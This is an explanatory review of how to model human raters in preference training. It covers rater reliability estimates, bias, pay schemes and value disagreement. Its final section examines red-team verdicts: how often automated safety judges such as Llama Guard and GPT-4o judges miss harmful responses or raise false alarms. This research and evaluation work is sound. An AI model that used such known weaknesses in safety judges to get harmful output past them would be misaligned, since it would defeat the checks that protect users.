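| Rater | Pairs | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Those on which several reward models disagreed | 396 (338) | 259 (186) |
| Most skilled for the pair | Those on which several reward models disagreed | 756 (334) | 890 (95) |
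| Most skilled for the pair | Two similar movements | 580 (262) | 950 (21) |
| Most skilled for the pair | A compromise between the two | 794 (196) | 939 (71) |

Choosing the right rater greatly improved walking. The improvement in balancing was also large, but it could be luck because results varied so much between runs. The choice of pairs made less difference.

The researchers tried pairing similar items because a comparison across two specialities may have no suitable judge. A rater of AI output would face this problem when one response has better code and the other has better legal advice. A programmer may find it easier to judge two responses that differ only in their code.

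In this experiment, the program had information on which rater was best for each pair. A developer would have to estimate that from the raters' work, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman say their early attempts suggest this is hard.

### Choosing whom to ask

A rater who makes occasional mistakes can be more useful than a more skilled one who makes none. If a rater never makes a mistake, their choices show which response is better but not by how much. When a rater occasionally picks the worse response, those mistakes show that the two are close in quality.

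When a developer already has a rough idea of the gap, the information that one more comparison adds about its size is

β² × P × (1 − P)

For a gap of 1, the information in one choice is 0.42 for the rater with a β of 2 and 0.06 for the rater with a β of 0.5, so the stronger rater's choice is seven times as informative. For a gap of 3, the figures are 0.010 and 0.037, so the weaker rater's choice is almost four times as informative.

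In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) built a program that picks the rater whose answer should reduce its error the most. They tested it on 21 simulated raters, with known βs from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. Over 100 questions, the program learned the value of each feature more accurately than if it had always asked the rater with the highest β. It began with high-β raters to learn which features were good or bad, then moved to lower-β raters to learn how much each one mattered.

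This advantage depends on raters making mistakes in the way the formula predicts. Errors that come from misclicks can't be used to estimate the gap. Developers can also learn about gaps by asking skilled raters how strongly they prefer a response, as many developers already do.

Freedman and colleagues also let a program choose when to ask. Each day in their main simulation, the program either recommends papers from one of three conferences or asks one of three professors to compare two kinds of paper. One professor guesses, one is barely better than guessing and one is almost always right. The program earned more reward than methods that gathered opinions for 50, 100 or 200 days and then stopped. But those methods relied on the second professor, who would choose correctly between the two most different kinds of paper only 52% of the time, given the relevance scores in the study's example.

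A fairer comparison was with a version of the program that could decide when to ask a professor but was assigned one at random. That version usually failed to find the best conference. In a second simulation, about vaccines, COVID-19 tests that differed in price and accuracy took the place of raters.

Both programs chose whom to ask but picked the questions at random. They also worked on problems with only three features or three kinds of item, small enough for a computer to track the probability of every possible set of rewards. A reward model for language has far too many parameters for that.

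### Estimating reliability during training

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that builds on techniques such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities take the place of the rewards.

RE-PO follows the same logic as the Dawid–Skene model, but the model in training supplies the second opinion that would otherwise come from other raters. Each rater has a reliability η, the chance that their label is correct. The method repeats these steps:

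1. Start every rater's η at 0.9.
2. For each label, take the probability p that the current model gives to the rater's choice, and calculate the probability w that the label is correct: w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
3. Train the model on the rater's choice with weight w and on the opposite choice with weight 1 − w.
4. Move each rater's η towards the average w of their recent labels.

Early in training, p is near 0.5 and w is close to 0.9, so training mostly follows the raters' choices. Suppose the model later gives a rater's choice only a 10% chance of being right. If the rater's η is 0.9, w falls to 0.5 and the label moves the model towards scoring the two responses equally. If η is 0.6, w is 0.14 and training mostly favours the response the rater rejected.

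In one training example, the instructions asked for only a number. The response labelled as better classified a film correctly but then invented more questions and answered them, some wrongly. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct.

The researchers combined RE-PO with four training methods and two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers, adjusting for length. RE-PO raised this win rate in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points, though a simpler method that treats every label as slightly uncertain did better in two of them. The datasets did not record who had supplied each label, so the researchers treated all the labels as one person's. RE-PO therefore could not distinguish good raters from bad ones, and the gains came from giving less weight to labels to which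 the model gave a low probability.

The largest gain, 7 points, shrank to between 1.6 and 4.9 points with other starting values of η or other speeds of updating. Without the adjustment for length, two of these settings did slightly worse than ordinary DPO.

Cao and colleagues estimated a separate η for each of the 227 raters in MultiPref, the dataset with both experts and crowdworkers. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama, and a second AI judge found similar gains. The researchers did not report a run on MultiPref with a single η for all raters, so it is unknown how much the rater identities contributed. The gain for Mistral was smaller than DPO's gain on the data without rater identities (3.0 points against 7.0), and the gain for Llama was slightly larger (4.4 against 3.3).

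RE-PO's estimates of rater reliability depend on the accuracy of the model that makes them. In a test with simulated raters, the researchers corrupted copies of a dataset by known amounts, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. They also proved that the estimates converge on the true values if the model's probabilities are perfect. But if the model reproduces a common misconception, RE-PO will underrate an expert who gets the point right, just as a majority vote does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

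### A separate β for each label

A skilled rater can still be misled by a particular cognitive bias. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the example of Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers used an AI judge to estimate the chance that each choice reflected such a bias, then lowered β, the rater's assumed rationality, for the suspect choices.

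The training questions covered 29 biases, with three biased labels for every correct one. The model trained with varying βs gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model. With a fixed β, accuracy fell below 2%. The choice of fixed value (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1) made little difference, as one would expect if a shared β only changes the scale of the rewards.

The researchers built the bias into the labels, and the gain depended on how well the AI judge recognised it. When the judge was more than 85% accurate, the trained model improved by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. When it was less than 55% accurate, the improvement was at most 1 point. A judge with over 85% accuracy could also be used to delete the biased labels or send them to a specialist, but the researchers did not compare these options.

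### Paying for careful work

Developers can also try to raise reliability by changing how they pay raters. Liu and colleagues present a theoretical analysis of two contracts. Under the first, raters get a bonus if they pass a check, for example by giving consistent answers on enough repeated pairs. Under the second, their pay rises steadily with their score.

They measure how far each contract falls short of an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful the rater is. With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

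bonus: 1 / √(n log n)  steady pay: 1 / n

Checking four times as many items therefore cuts the shortfall by a little more than half under a bonus and by three-quarters under steady pay. A bonus encourages extra care mainly near the pass mark, and a careful rater can still lose it through bad luck. The result describes what happens as the number of checks grows, so it doesn't show which contract is better with only 20 checks.

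In the earlier example, careful raters agreed with an expert on 65% of pairs and with their own earlier answers on 95%. Under the theory, if a rater reads 80% of the pairs carefully, one repeated pair then provides about 18 times as much information about the rater's care as one expert check.

This analysis involved no real workers. It measures quality by how careful raters are, not by what they know, so a rater who made the same mistakes each time a pair was repeated would still earn full pay. Bonuses also made no meaningful difference in the earlier experiment where people corrected AI-suggested labels.

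### Comparisons from ordinary users

Chatbot users sometimes see two responses to their own question and click on the one they prefer. They know what they wanted, but they have no reason to choose carefully, and the company can't slip test questions into their conversations. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest producing the two responses with models of unequal quality. If careful users prefer the stronger model on a share μ of pairs, someone who pays attention to a share η of them will choose it with probability

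½ + η(μ − ½)

When μ is 74%, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, and one who pays attention to a fifth of the pairs chooses it 55% of the time. This method needs an anchor too, because a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or attentive to a fifth of the pairs with μ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts label a few tens of pairs.

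The idea was tested on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to play the part of an attentive user. A language model was then trained either on all users' choices or only on those of the 80% who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often each version beat the original model.

| μ | All users | Users who seemed attentive | Users who really were attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
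| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, careful and careless users look the same, so filtering achieves nothing. The method may also misjudge real users whose questions are easy for both models, because they will choose the weaker model about half the time, however carefully they read. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar questions to reduce this problem.

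### Is modelling raters better than replacing them?

None of these experiments compares modelling raters with dropping the worst ones or spending the same money on better labels, but the information formula gives a rough idea of what to expect. The table is for pairs with a gap of 1 and assumes that the developer knows every β. It gives the value of ten raters as the equivalent number of raters with a β of 2.

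| Group | Keep all and model their βs | Drop the weaker raters | Replace the weaker raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with β = 2, two with β = 0.5 | 8.3 | 8 | 10 |
| Five with β = 2, five with β = 1 | 7.3 | 5 | 10 |

If a few raters are very poor, modelling their skill is barely better than dropping them. Modelling is more useful when many raters are mediocre, because their labels still contain information. Replacing the weaker raters is best in both cases if the developer can find and afford good ones. NVIDIA's reward model scored 23 points higher on RewardBench when trained on the second HelpSteer dataset, though better labels were not the only change.

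Developers need many labels to estimate β. Even if the gap were known to be 1, an estimate from 20 comparisons would have a standard error of 0.46 for a rater whose true β is 0.5. MultiPref has about 180 labels per rater on average, which would reduce the error to about 0.15. But splitting those labels across ten subjects would leave only 18 for each, too few to measure a speciality. A low β may also reflect unusual taste rather than poor judgment, and developers may not be able to tell which from the data alone.

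Most published preference datasets don't identify who gave each label, or have too few labels from each rater for these methods. A code number for each rater would link their labels without revealing their name. Researchers could then train two reward models on the same data, one that estimates each rater's reliability separately and one that treats all raters as equally reliable, and measure how much the separate estimates help.

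## When is disagreement a difference of values and not of skill?

Two raters may give opposite labels because one missed an error, or because they want different things from a response. How to handle the disagreement depends on what the developer wants the raters for.

### Three accounts of a rater's job

Coyne describes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, they apply the developer's own views to new cases, as OpenAI's raters did for InstructGPT. In the second, they supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, they have authority as members of the public to decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts because of who they are, even if the developer thinks it is wrong. Coyne compares a panel of such raters to a small legislature. The panel would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer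 would probably have to agree to be bound by its decisions.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a rap song, and the response gives the wrong release year and quotes a slur from the lyrics. Of 100 raters, 20 say the year is wrong and 20 say the quotation is offensive. The 80 who missed the wrong year made a mistake, so the developer should give more weight to raters who know the subject or look things up. But if the developer wants to know what the public thinks of the slur, the ratings suggest that a fifth of people object to it, and dropping the 20 raters who objected would make that estimate worse.

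If the developer only wants its own policy on slurs applied, it can drop anyone who misapplies it. The table adapts Coyne's recommendations.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check their answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People who judge as the developer would | Compare with the developer's answers | Usually a single verdict |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Use an answer key or agreement | Usually a single verdict |
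| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Not by agreement | Keep the share giving each answer |
| Decide on the public's behalf | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | Use a rule that people can accept as fair |

Some questions may call for public authority even though they have a factual answer. Coyne's example is who won the 2020 US election. The result is a fact, but whether a chatbot should state it or decline to discuss it is a political choice.

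If a company wants to learn community standards but removes raters who disagree with its staff, it will learn its staff's standards instead. If it also presents the raters as representatives of the public, it may seem to have handed over responsibility for decisions it still controls.

### How much disagreement comes from taste?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that raters chose different winners, and at least one rater had more than a slight preference, on about 39% of the response pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

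Three of the researchers then examined 50 such pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

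Errors contributed to the disagreement in only a minority of these pairs. But the researchers were inferring other people's reasons, and they agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (kappa was just under 0.6). Some apparent differences of taste may also be temporary, since raters often contradict themselves when they see the same pair again.

NVIDIA's filter removed the most disputed pairs from HelpSteer2, so it probably discarded differences of taste as well as mistakes. Training on every rater's label doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models still favoured one response on divisive pairs about as strongly as on pairs where raters agreed. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response distinguished the two kinds of pair better, with an AUC 0.16 higher. AI judges also tended to pick a clear winner when people were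 divided, which could penalise a model for asking what an unclear request meant.

### Do safety ratings differ between groups?

In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers recruited a mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups, and removed 19 people for poor work. Among the remaining 104, Latine raters agreed with one another more than raters in other ethnic groups did on a chance-corrected measure. On two other measures, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least.

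These results show that some groups share a standard more closely than others, but not which groups are stricter. Two earlier studies give more direct evidence. In one, cited by Aroyo and colleagues, African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from people in neither group. In the other, cited by Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) in *NUTMEG*, conservatives were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

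Safety experts also labelled the DICES conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Whether the crowd was too lenient or the experts too severe depends on whether the aim was to apply the experts' policy or to learn what the public considers unsafe.

Recruiting more people from a group may not be enough to make a model reflect that group's views. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that content-moderation models were consistently far from the judgments of one demographic group, even though it was the largest in the pool, with 169 members. The paper suggests that the models acquired this bias from the text they were first trained on, before any training on raters' labels.

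Demographic groups are also a crude guide to individual values. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) recommends looking for patterns in how people rate instead of relying only on their demographics.

### The argument against weighting by skill

Critics of quality filters worry that they silence minorities. The argument can be set out in six steps:

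1. On some questions, careful people have different standards and none of them is mistaken.
2. One standard is usually more common among the raters than the others.
3. Scores based on agreement, including peer-based scores and Dawid–Skene estimates, treat the common answer as correct.
4. People with a less common standard therefore get lower scores, however carefully they work.
5. Weighting raters by these scores, or removing the lowest scorers, reduces those people's influence.
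6. Developers should not reduce people's influence because of their values.

Suppose 70% of raters would flag 20 of 100 responses as harmful, while the other 30% apply a stricter standard and would flag those 20 plus 20 more. A careful rater with the stricter standard matches the majority verdict on 80 responses, the same number as someone who clicks "safe" every time without reading. A rater with the common standard who guesses on 30 of the responses matches it on about 85. If the developer requires 82% agreement with the majority, it will dismiss all the careful, stricter raters and probably keep the one who guesses.

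Weighting raters has a similar effect to dismissing them, but a weaker one. If the developer estimates that the stricter raters are 80% accurate and everyone else is 95% accurate, log-odds weights reduce the stricter group's share of the vote from 30% to 17%.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found the same problem in real data, where filters meant to remove careless raters often removed people who disagreed instead. They used DICES and a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, because both datasets kept the answers of people whom the original researchers had identified as careless. They ranked raters using Cohen's kappa, MACE and CrowdTruth, then removed the lowest scorers. Filtering worked best when it removed fewer than 5% of raters. Beyond that, the average answers moved further from those of the careful raters. In the survey, no filter identified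 careless workers more accurately than assuming that everyone was careful.

Most careless raters looked much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over, whereas many filters are designed to catch random answers.

The third step doesn't apply to scores from an answer key, since a rater's view of slurs doesn't affect their score on a test about, for example, the release years of songs. The sixth step depends on the rater's role. A company that wants its chatbot to sound formal can reasonably drop raters who keep rewarding jokes, but not if it claims to be measuring those raters' opinions.

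Equal votes don't protect minorities either. In the example, the stricter 30% would lose every disputed verdict under a simple majority. A developer that wants their view to count has to record the share of raters who flagged each response, not only the majority verdict, or give the group a say in some other way.

Selecting for knowledge can even give minorities more influence. Coyne notes that people exposed to a harm may be the only ones who can foresee it. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) accordingly pays attention to the groups that a text may harm. Professional expertise can be a poor substitute for direct experience. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), academic and clinical experts often overestimate how much of a simplified text people with intellectual disabilities will understand. The intended readers are better judges of whether the text is clear.

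### Can carelessness be measured separately?

Differences in values are no reason to keep raters who don't read the responses. Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to identify these raters without penalising dissent. It adapts MACE's model of careless raters by allowing each group its own true answer, so it compares raters mainly with others in their group.

The researchers simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. NUTMEG's estimates of how careful each rater was had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE's. But the simulated raters in each group all shared the same standard, as NUTMEG assumes. When real raters don't, a careful person who disagrees with their own group can still look careless.

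Recovering a small group's answers takes many labels per item. In another simulation, five labels per item recovered the minority's answers with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the pool, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%. In real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on labels from majority vote or MACE. The difference was not significant for offensiveness ratings, perhaps because people disagreed as much within groups as between them.

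### Separating the two in practice

Coyne recommends splitting a rating into separate questions. For the response about the rap song, a developer could ask whether the release year is correct, whether the rater finds the quotation offensive, and whether it breaks the company's written policy. The developer can use an answer key to score raters on the release year and on clear cases under the policy, but should not score their answers about whether they find the quotation offensive.

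People who fail the factual test can still answer the question about offence. Excluding them from it could change whose values the developer hears, for example by leaving out people who had less schooling or who speak English as a second language. To check that raters are careful on questions of value, the developer can repeat some items, look for implausibly fast work, and ask something simple about the content, such as whether the response quotes a slur.

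The developer should then compare the pool before and after removing any raters. Aroyo and colleagues identified poor work mainly by speed and unvarying answers, not by disagreement with the majority. Their published counts show which raters they removed.

| Group | Before | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 (23%) |
| Women | 62 | 5 (8%) |
| Asian | 26 | 5 (19%) |
| Black | 29 | 6 (21%) |
| Latine | 22 | 0 |
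| Multiracial | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| White | 30 | 5 (17%) |

The filter reduced men from half of the pool to 45%. If men and women were equally likely to be removed, a gap this large would occur only about 4% of the time. The men may have been more careless, so the gap doesn't prove that the filter was unfair. The developer could recruit more men, or restore the balance by counting each remaining man's answer 1.30 times and each woman's 1.09 times. It should also check whether the removals changed the verdicts, because two people from the same group may have very different values.

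### Combining preferences that really differ

After removing careless raters, the developer still has to decide whose preferences the reward model should reflect. Liu and colleagues list several options, including the average preference, the preferences of particular groups and those of each user.

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) aim to estimate the average preference across people, counting how strongly each person prefers one response to another. A standard reward model can get this average wrong because it gives too little weight to strong preferences. Someone for whom response A is 5 points better than B chooses A 99.3% of the time. If A is 10 points better, that rises only to almost 100%, so the choices barely show that the preference is twice as strong.

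The sign estimator ignores these percentages and asks only which response people choose more often. It looks for the rewards r that maximise

sum of y × sign(r(A) − r(B))

over all the recorded choices, where y is 1 if the rater chose A and −1 if the rater chose B. Each choice adds 1 if the reward model ranks the responses in the same order as the rater, and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. The sign function jumps suddenly from −1 to 1, which makes training difficult, so the researchers replace it with a smooth curve that gets steeper as training goes on.

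The method assumes that people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. Suppose three people value A over B by −1, 1 and 3 points, which are symmetric around their average of 1. They choose A 27%, 73% and 95% of the time, or 65% overall, so A is both more popular and more highly valued on average. Aouad and colleagues prove that the more popular response always has the higher average value when preferences are symmetric.

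The sign estimator can fail when its assumptions don't hold. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 5. The average favours B by 0.8 points, but people choose A 51% of the time, so both a standard reward model and the sign estimator would favour A. The sign estimator therefore doesn't protect a minority with strong feelings against a larger group that cares only a little.

To test the sign estimator, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini simulate 200 real survey respondents choosing between responses in 43,834 pairs. The preferences were not symmetric, but the sign estimator still did better than the standard method. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences (0° is a perfect match) was 41° with the sign estimator and 63° with the standard method. The reward model contradicted the average preference on 8% of pairs, down from about 12% with the standard method.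 The sign estimator also beat a method that sorted raters into two, three or five groups and fitted a reward model to each. A 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* reports more accurate predictions on real human feedback too.

The estimator may need a lot of data. In the researchers' analysis, the guaranteed limit on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the limit takes about eight times as many comparisons. The estimator also doesn't identify careless raters. People who choose at random pull every result towards 50% without changing which response is ahead on average, but people who always pick the longer response can change the winner.

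*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that the average can't be learned from anonymous choices in general, so the sign estimator needs an extra assumption such as symmetry. Knowing which choices came from the same person helps, and even two labels per person can improve the result. The code numbers that developers use to estimate each rater's skill are therefore also useful for studying raters' values.

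A developer may not want to average people's opinions. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes training a model to reflect opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, so that a view held by 30% of people still has some influence.

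## How should red-team verdicts be decided?

Red-team verdicts are more lopsided than comparisons between two responses, because most attacks on a well-defended model fail. Wan and colleagues collected 1,040 responses to one type of attack, and their human annotator judged only 48 (4.6%) harmful. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time and makes the model look less safe than it is, but a miss can leave a dangerous flaw in a product. Some verdicts also need specialist knowledge, since few raters can tell whether a model's chemistry is correct.

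When harmful responses are rare, even a good rater's flags are often wrong. A rater who catches 95% of the 48 harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of the 992 harmless ones would make about 46 correct flags and 50 false ones, so only 48% of the flags would be right. Wrongly flagging only 1% of the harmless responses would raise that share to 82%. Catching every harmful response while still wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones would raise it only to 49%.

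False alarms also inflate the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a rater or program counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula:

measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The rater with a 5% false-alarm rate would report a success rate of 9.2%, twice the true one. A developer who knows both error rates can correct for this by solving the formula for the true rate. But the error rates may change from one model to the next. In an example from the paper, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and an AI judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. Its verdicts still give success rates of 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because it makes more false alarms and fewer misses on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore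 recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model and type of attack.

### Eight evaluators, one set of responses

Wan and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the evaluator. They used 520 harmful requests to attack two of Meta's models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and gave the same responses to eight automated evaluators from published research. One evaluator searches for refusal phrases, three are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text, and four are prompts that have GPT-4o act as a judge. The first author labelled every response under a written criterion, without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

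| Evaluator | Missed, of 48 harmful | False alarms, of 992 harmless | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% |
| AI judge, scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% |
| AI judge, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 76% |
| AI judge, scale, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 63% |
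| AI judge, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 83% |

All eight evaluators called 918 responses harmless and 10 harmful. They disagreed only on the other 112, but those contained 39 of the 48 harmful responses.

The best evaluator depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful response compared with raising a false alarm. The yes-or-no judge with criteria made the fewest mistakes (17) and agreed most closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. Llama Guard 3 made 23 mistakes but missed six fewer harmful responses. If a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, Llama Guard 3 is the better choice.

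Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the third and one of the AI judges treated it as parody. Others came from plain errors. OpenAI Moderation, for example, often flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. On one judge's five-point scale, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only the top score did.

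These differences can change which model looks safer. The rates from the human labels were similar for Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier put Llama 2's rate at more than twice Llama 3's, while OpenAI Moderation put Llama 3's at more than twice Llama 2's. Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. All the human labels came from one person, who could not check every claim, so Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

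### Automated evaluators on other attacks

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) found the same instability in Garak, a popular program that attacks a model in many ways and reports how often the attacks succeed. They compared Garak's own evaluators, most of which follow fixed rules, with an AI judge on about 23,000 responses. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those categories.

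A second AI judge then supplied reference verdicts for those 22 categories. Garak's evaluators matched 72% of them and the first AI judge matched 89%. These rates measure agreement with another model, although that model agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of 200 sampled responses. The fixed rules did better than the AI judge in four categories, so replacing every evaluator with the judge was slightly worse than replacing only some. A majority vote of three AI judges matched 88.1% of the reference verdicts, while the best of the three alone matched 89.3%.

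*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of 6,642 responses flagged by one automated judge to be harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other safety judges did little better than chance. This probably understates how well they would do in ordinary use, because the first judge had already filtered out most of the obvious refusals. More worryingly, on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

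False alarms matter most when an attacker tries many times and a single flag counts as success. If an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 failed attempts is 63%. A developer can reduce this problem by having a person confirm flagged responses before counting an attack as a success.

### How well do people agree?

Human verdicts vary too. In 2022, for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic's researchers had three reviewers judge each of 1,000 attacks but deliberately left "harmful" undefined. With the five-point ratings reduced to yes or no, the reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.55.

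Later studies with written criteria have sometimes found much closer agreement. In *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025), pairs of people checked an AI judge's verdicts on disinformation about the United States and India. Kappa among the two people and the judge was 0.96 for the United States and 0.65 for India. Most of the gap came from one reviewer of the Indian material who was reluctant to call an attack successful. Lowering the cutoff from 4 to 3 on the five-point scale raised kappa to 0.985. This suggests that the reviewers ranked the responses in almost the same way but differed in severity, which a developer can correct.

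Experts can agree closely on technical material. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three experts score how well models resisted attacks involving dangerous chemistry and biology, and how usable the harmful answers were. Their intraclass correlations, which are 1 when raters give identical scores, were 0.91 and 0.85. An AI judge ranked the cases in a broadly similar order but scored them 24 and 18 points higher on a 100-point scale. With a fixed pass mark, the verdict would therefore depend on who did the scoring. Experts may still disagree about what counts as misuse. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), expert reviewers agreed that the biology, nuclear and hacking test prompts were clearly about misuse, but gave more mixed ratings to the chemistry and explosives prompts.

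In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on mental health. They agreed little (intraclass correlations of 0.09 to 0.30), and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they had different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the user engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

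Clinicians agreed much more closely in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), at about 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. They chose from a few defined categories, such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which may have helped. But the psychiatrists also had a detailed rubric, so a rubric alone doesn't guarantee agreement.

### Choosing a decision rule

The costs of the two mistakes, which set the best threshold for a single rater, can also settle a split vote. Let P be the probability, given the votes, that a response is harmful. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, passing the response costs P × M on average and flagging it costs (1 − P) × F, so flagging is cheaper when

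P > F / (F + M)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag any response with more than a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of being harmful.

Suppose three raters judge the 1,040 responses and make mistakes independently. Each catches 80% of the harmful responses. Rater A wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, while B and C each wrongly flag 5%. Before anyone votes, the odds of harm are 48 to 992, or 0.048. A flag from A multiplies the odds by 80 (0.80/0.01), and each "harmless" vote from B or C multiplies them by 0.21 (0.20/0.95). If only A flags a response, the odds are

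0.048 × 80 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.17

This is a probability of about 15%, so the developer should treat the response as harmful even though two of the three raters disagree. If only B flags it, the probability is 3% and the response passes. If B and C flag it and A doesn't, the probability is 71%.

The table compares this weighted vote with three other rules. Under the last rule, a specialist who catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones decides every case where the three raters disagree. In the cost column, a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10.

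| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | 0.4 | 106 | 110 |
| Majority vote | 5.0 | 3 | 53 |
| Weighted vote, 9% threshold | 3.5 | 12 | 47 |
| Specialist decides split cases | 1.5 | 5 | 21, plus 129 specialist checks |

The weighted vote is only slightly better than the majority vote, and it requires good estimates of each rater's error rates. Letting one flag decide is the best of the first three rules only if a miss is more than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. A lab might well judge misses to be that bad for weapons, but not for rude jokes, so it makes sense to set a different threshold for each kind of harm. Sending split cases to a specialist is worthwhile here if each check is less than about a fifth as burdensome as a false alarm.

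### Sending split cases to specialists

Escalation could save a reviewer from reading most of the responses in Wan and colleagues' study. All eight evaluators passed 918 of the 1,040 responses, and at most three of those were harmful, because Llama Guard 3, one of the eight, missed only three harmful responses. A reviewer who applied the annotator's standard to the other 122 would therefore find at least 45 of the 48 harmful responses.

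As with comparisons, a specialist should also check some unanimous verdicts for shared mistakes, but a small random sample gives limited reassurance. If 25 of the 918 unanimous passes were harmful, a specialist who checked 100 of them would have about a 5% chance of finding none. It would be better to check more of the responses on the most dangerous subjects, where missing a harmful one would do the most damage.

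The specialist has to suit the question. A practitioner in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* said it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate, yet none of the study's 22 practitioners had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. A chemist can settle a dispute about whether a reaction would work, but a fourth psychiatrist might only add another clinical philosophy to the disagreement.

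### Who should define harm?

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that where a law or company policy governs the behaviour, the ideal standard is an expert's decision on whether the response breaks that law or policy. Researchers often have no such standard. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an automated evaluator.

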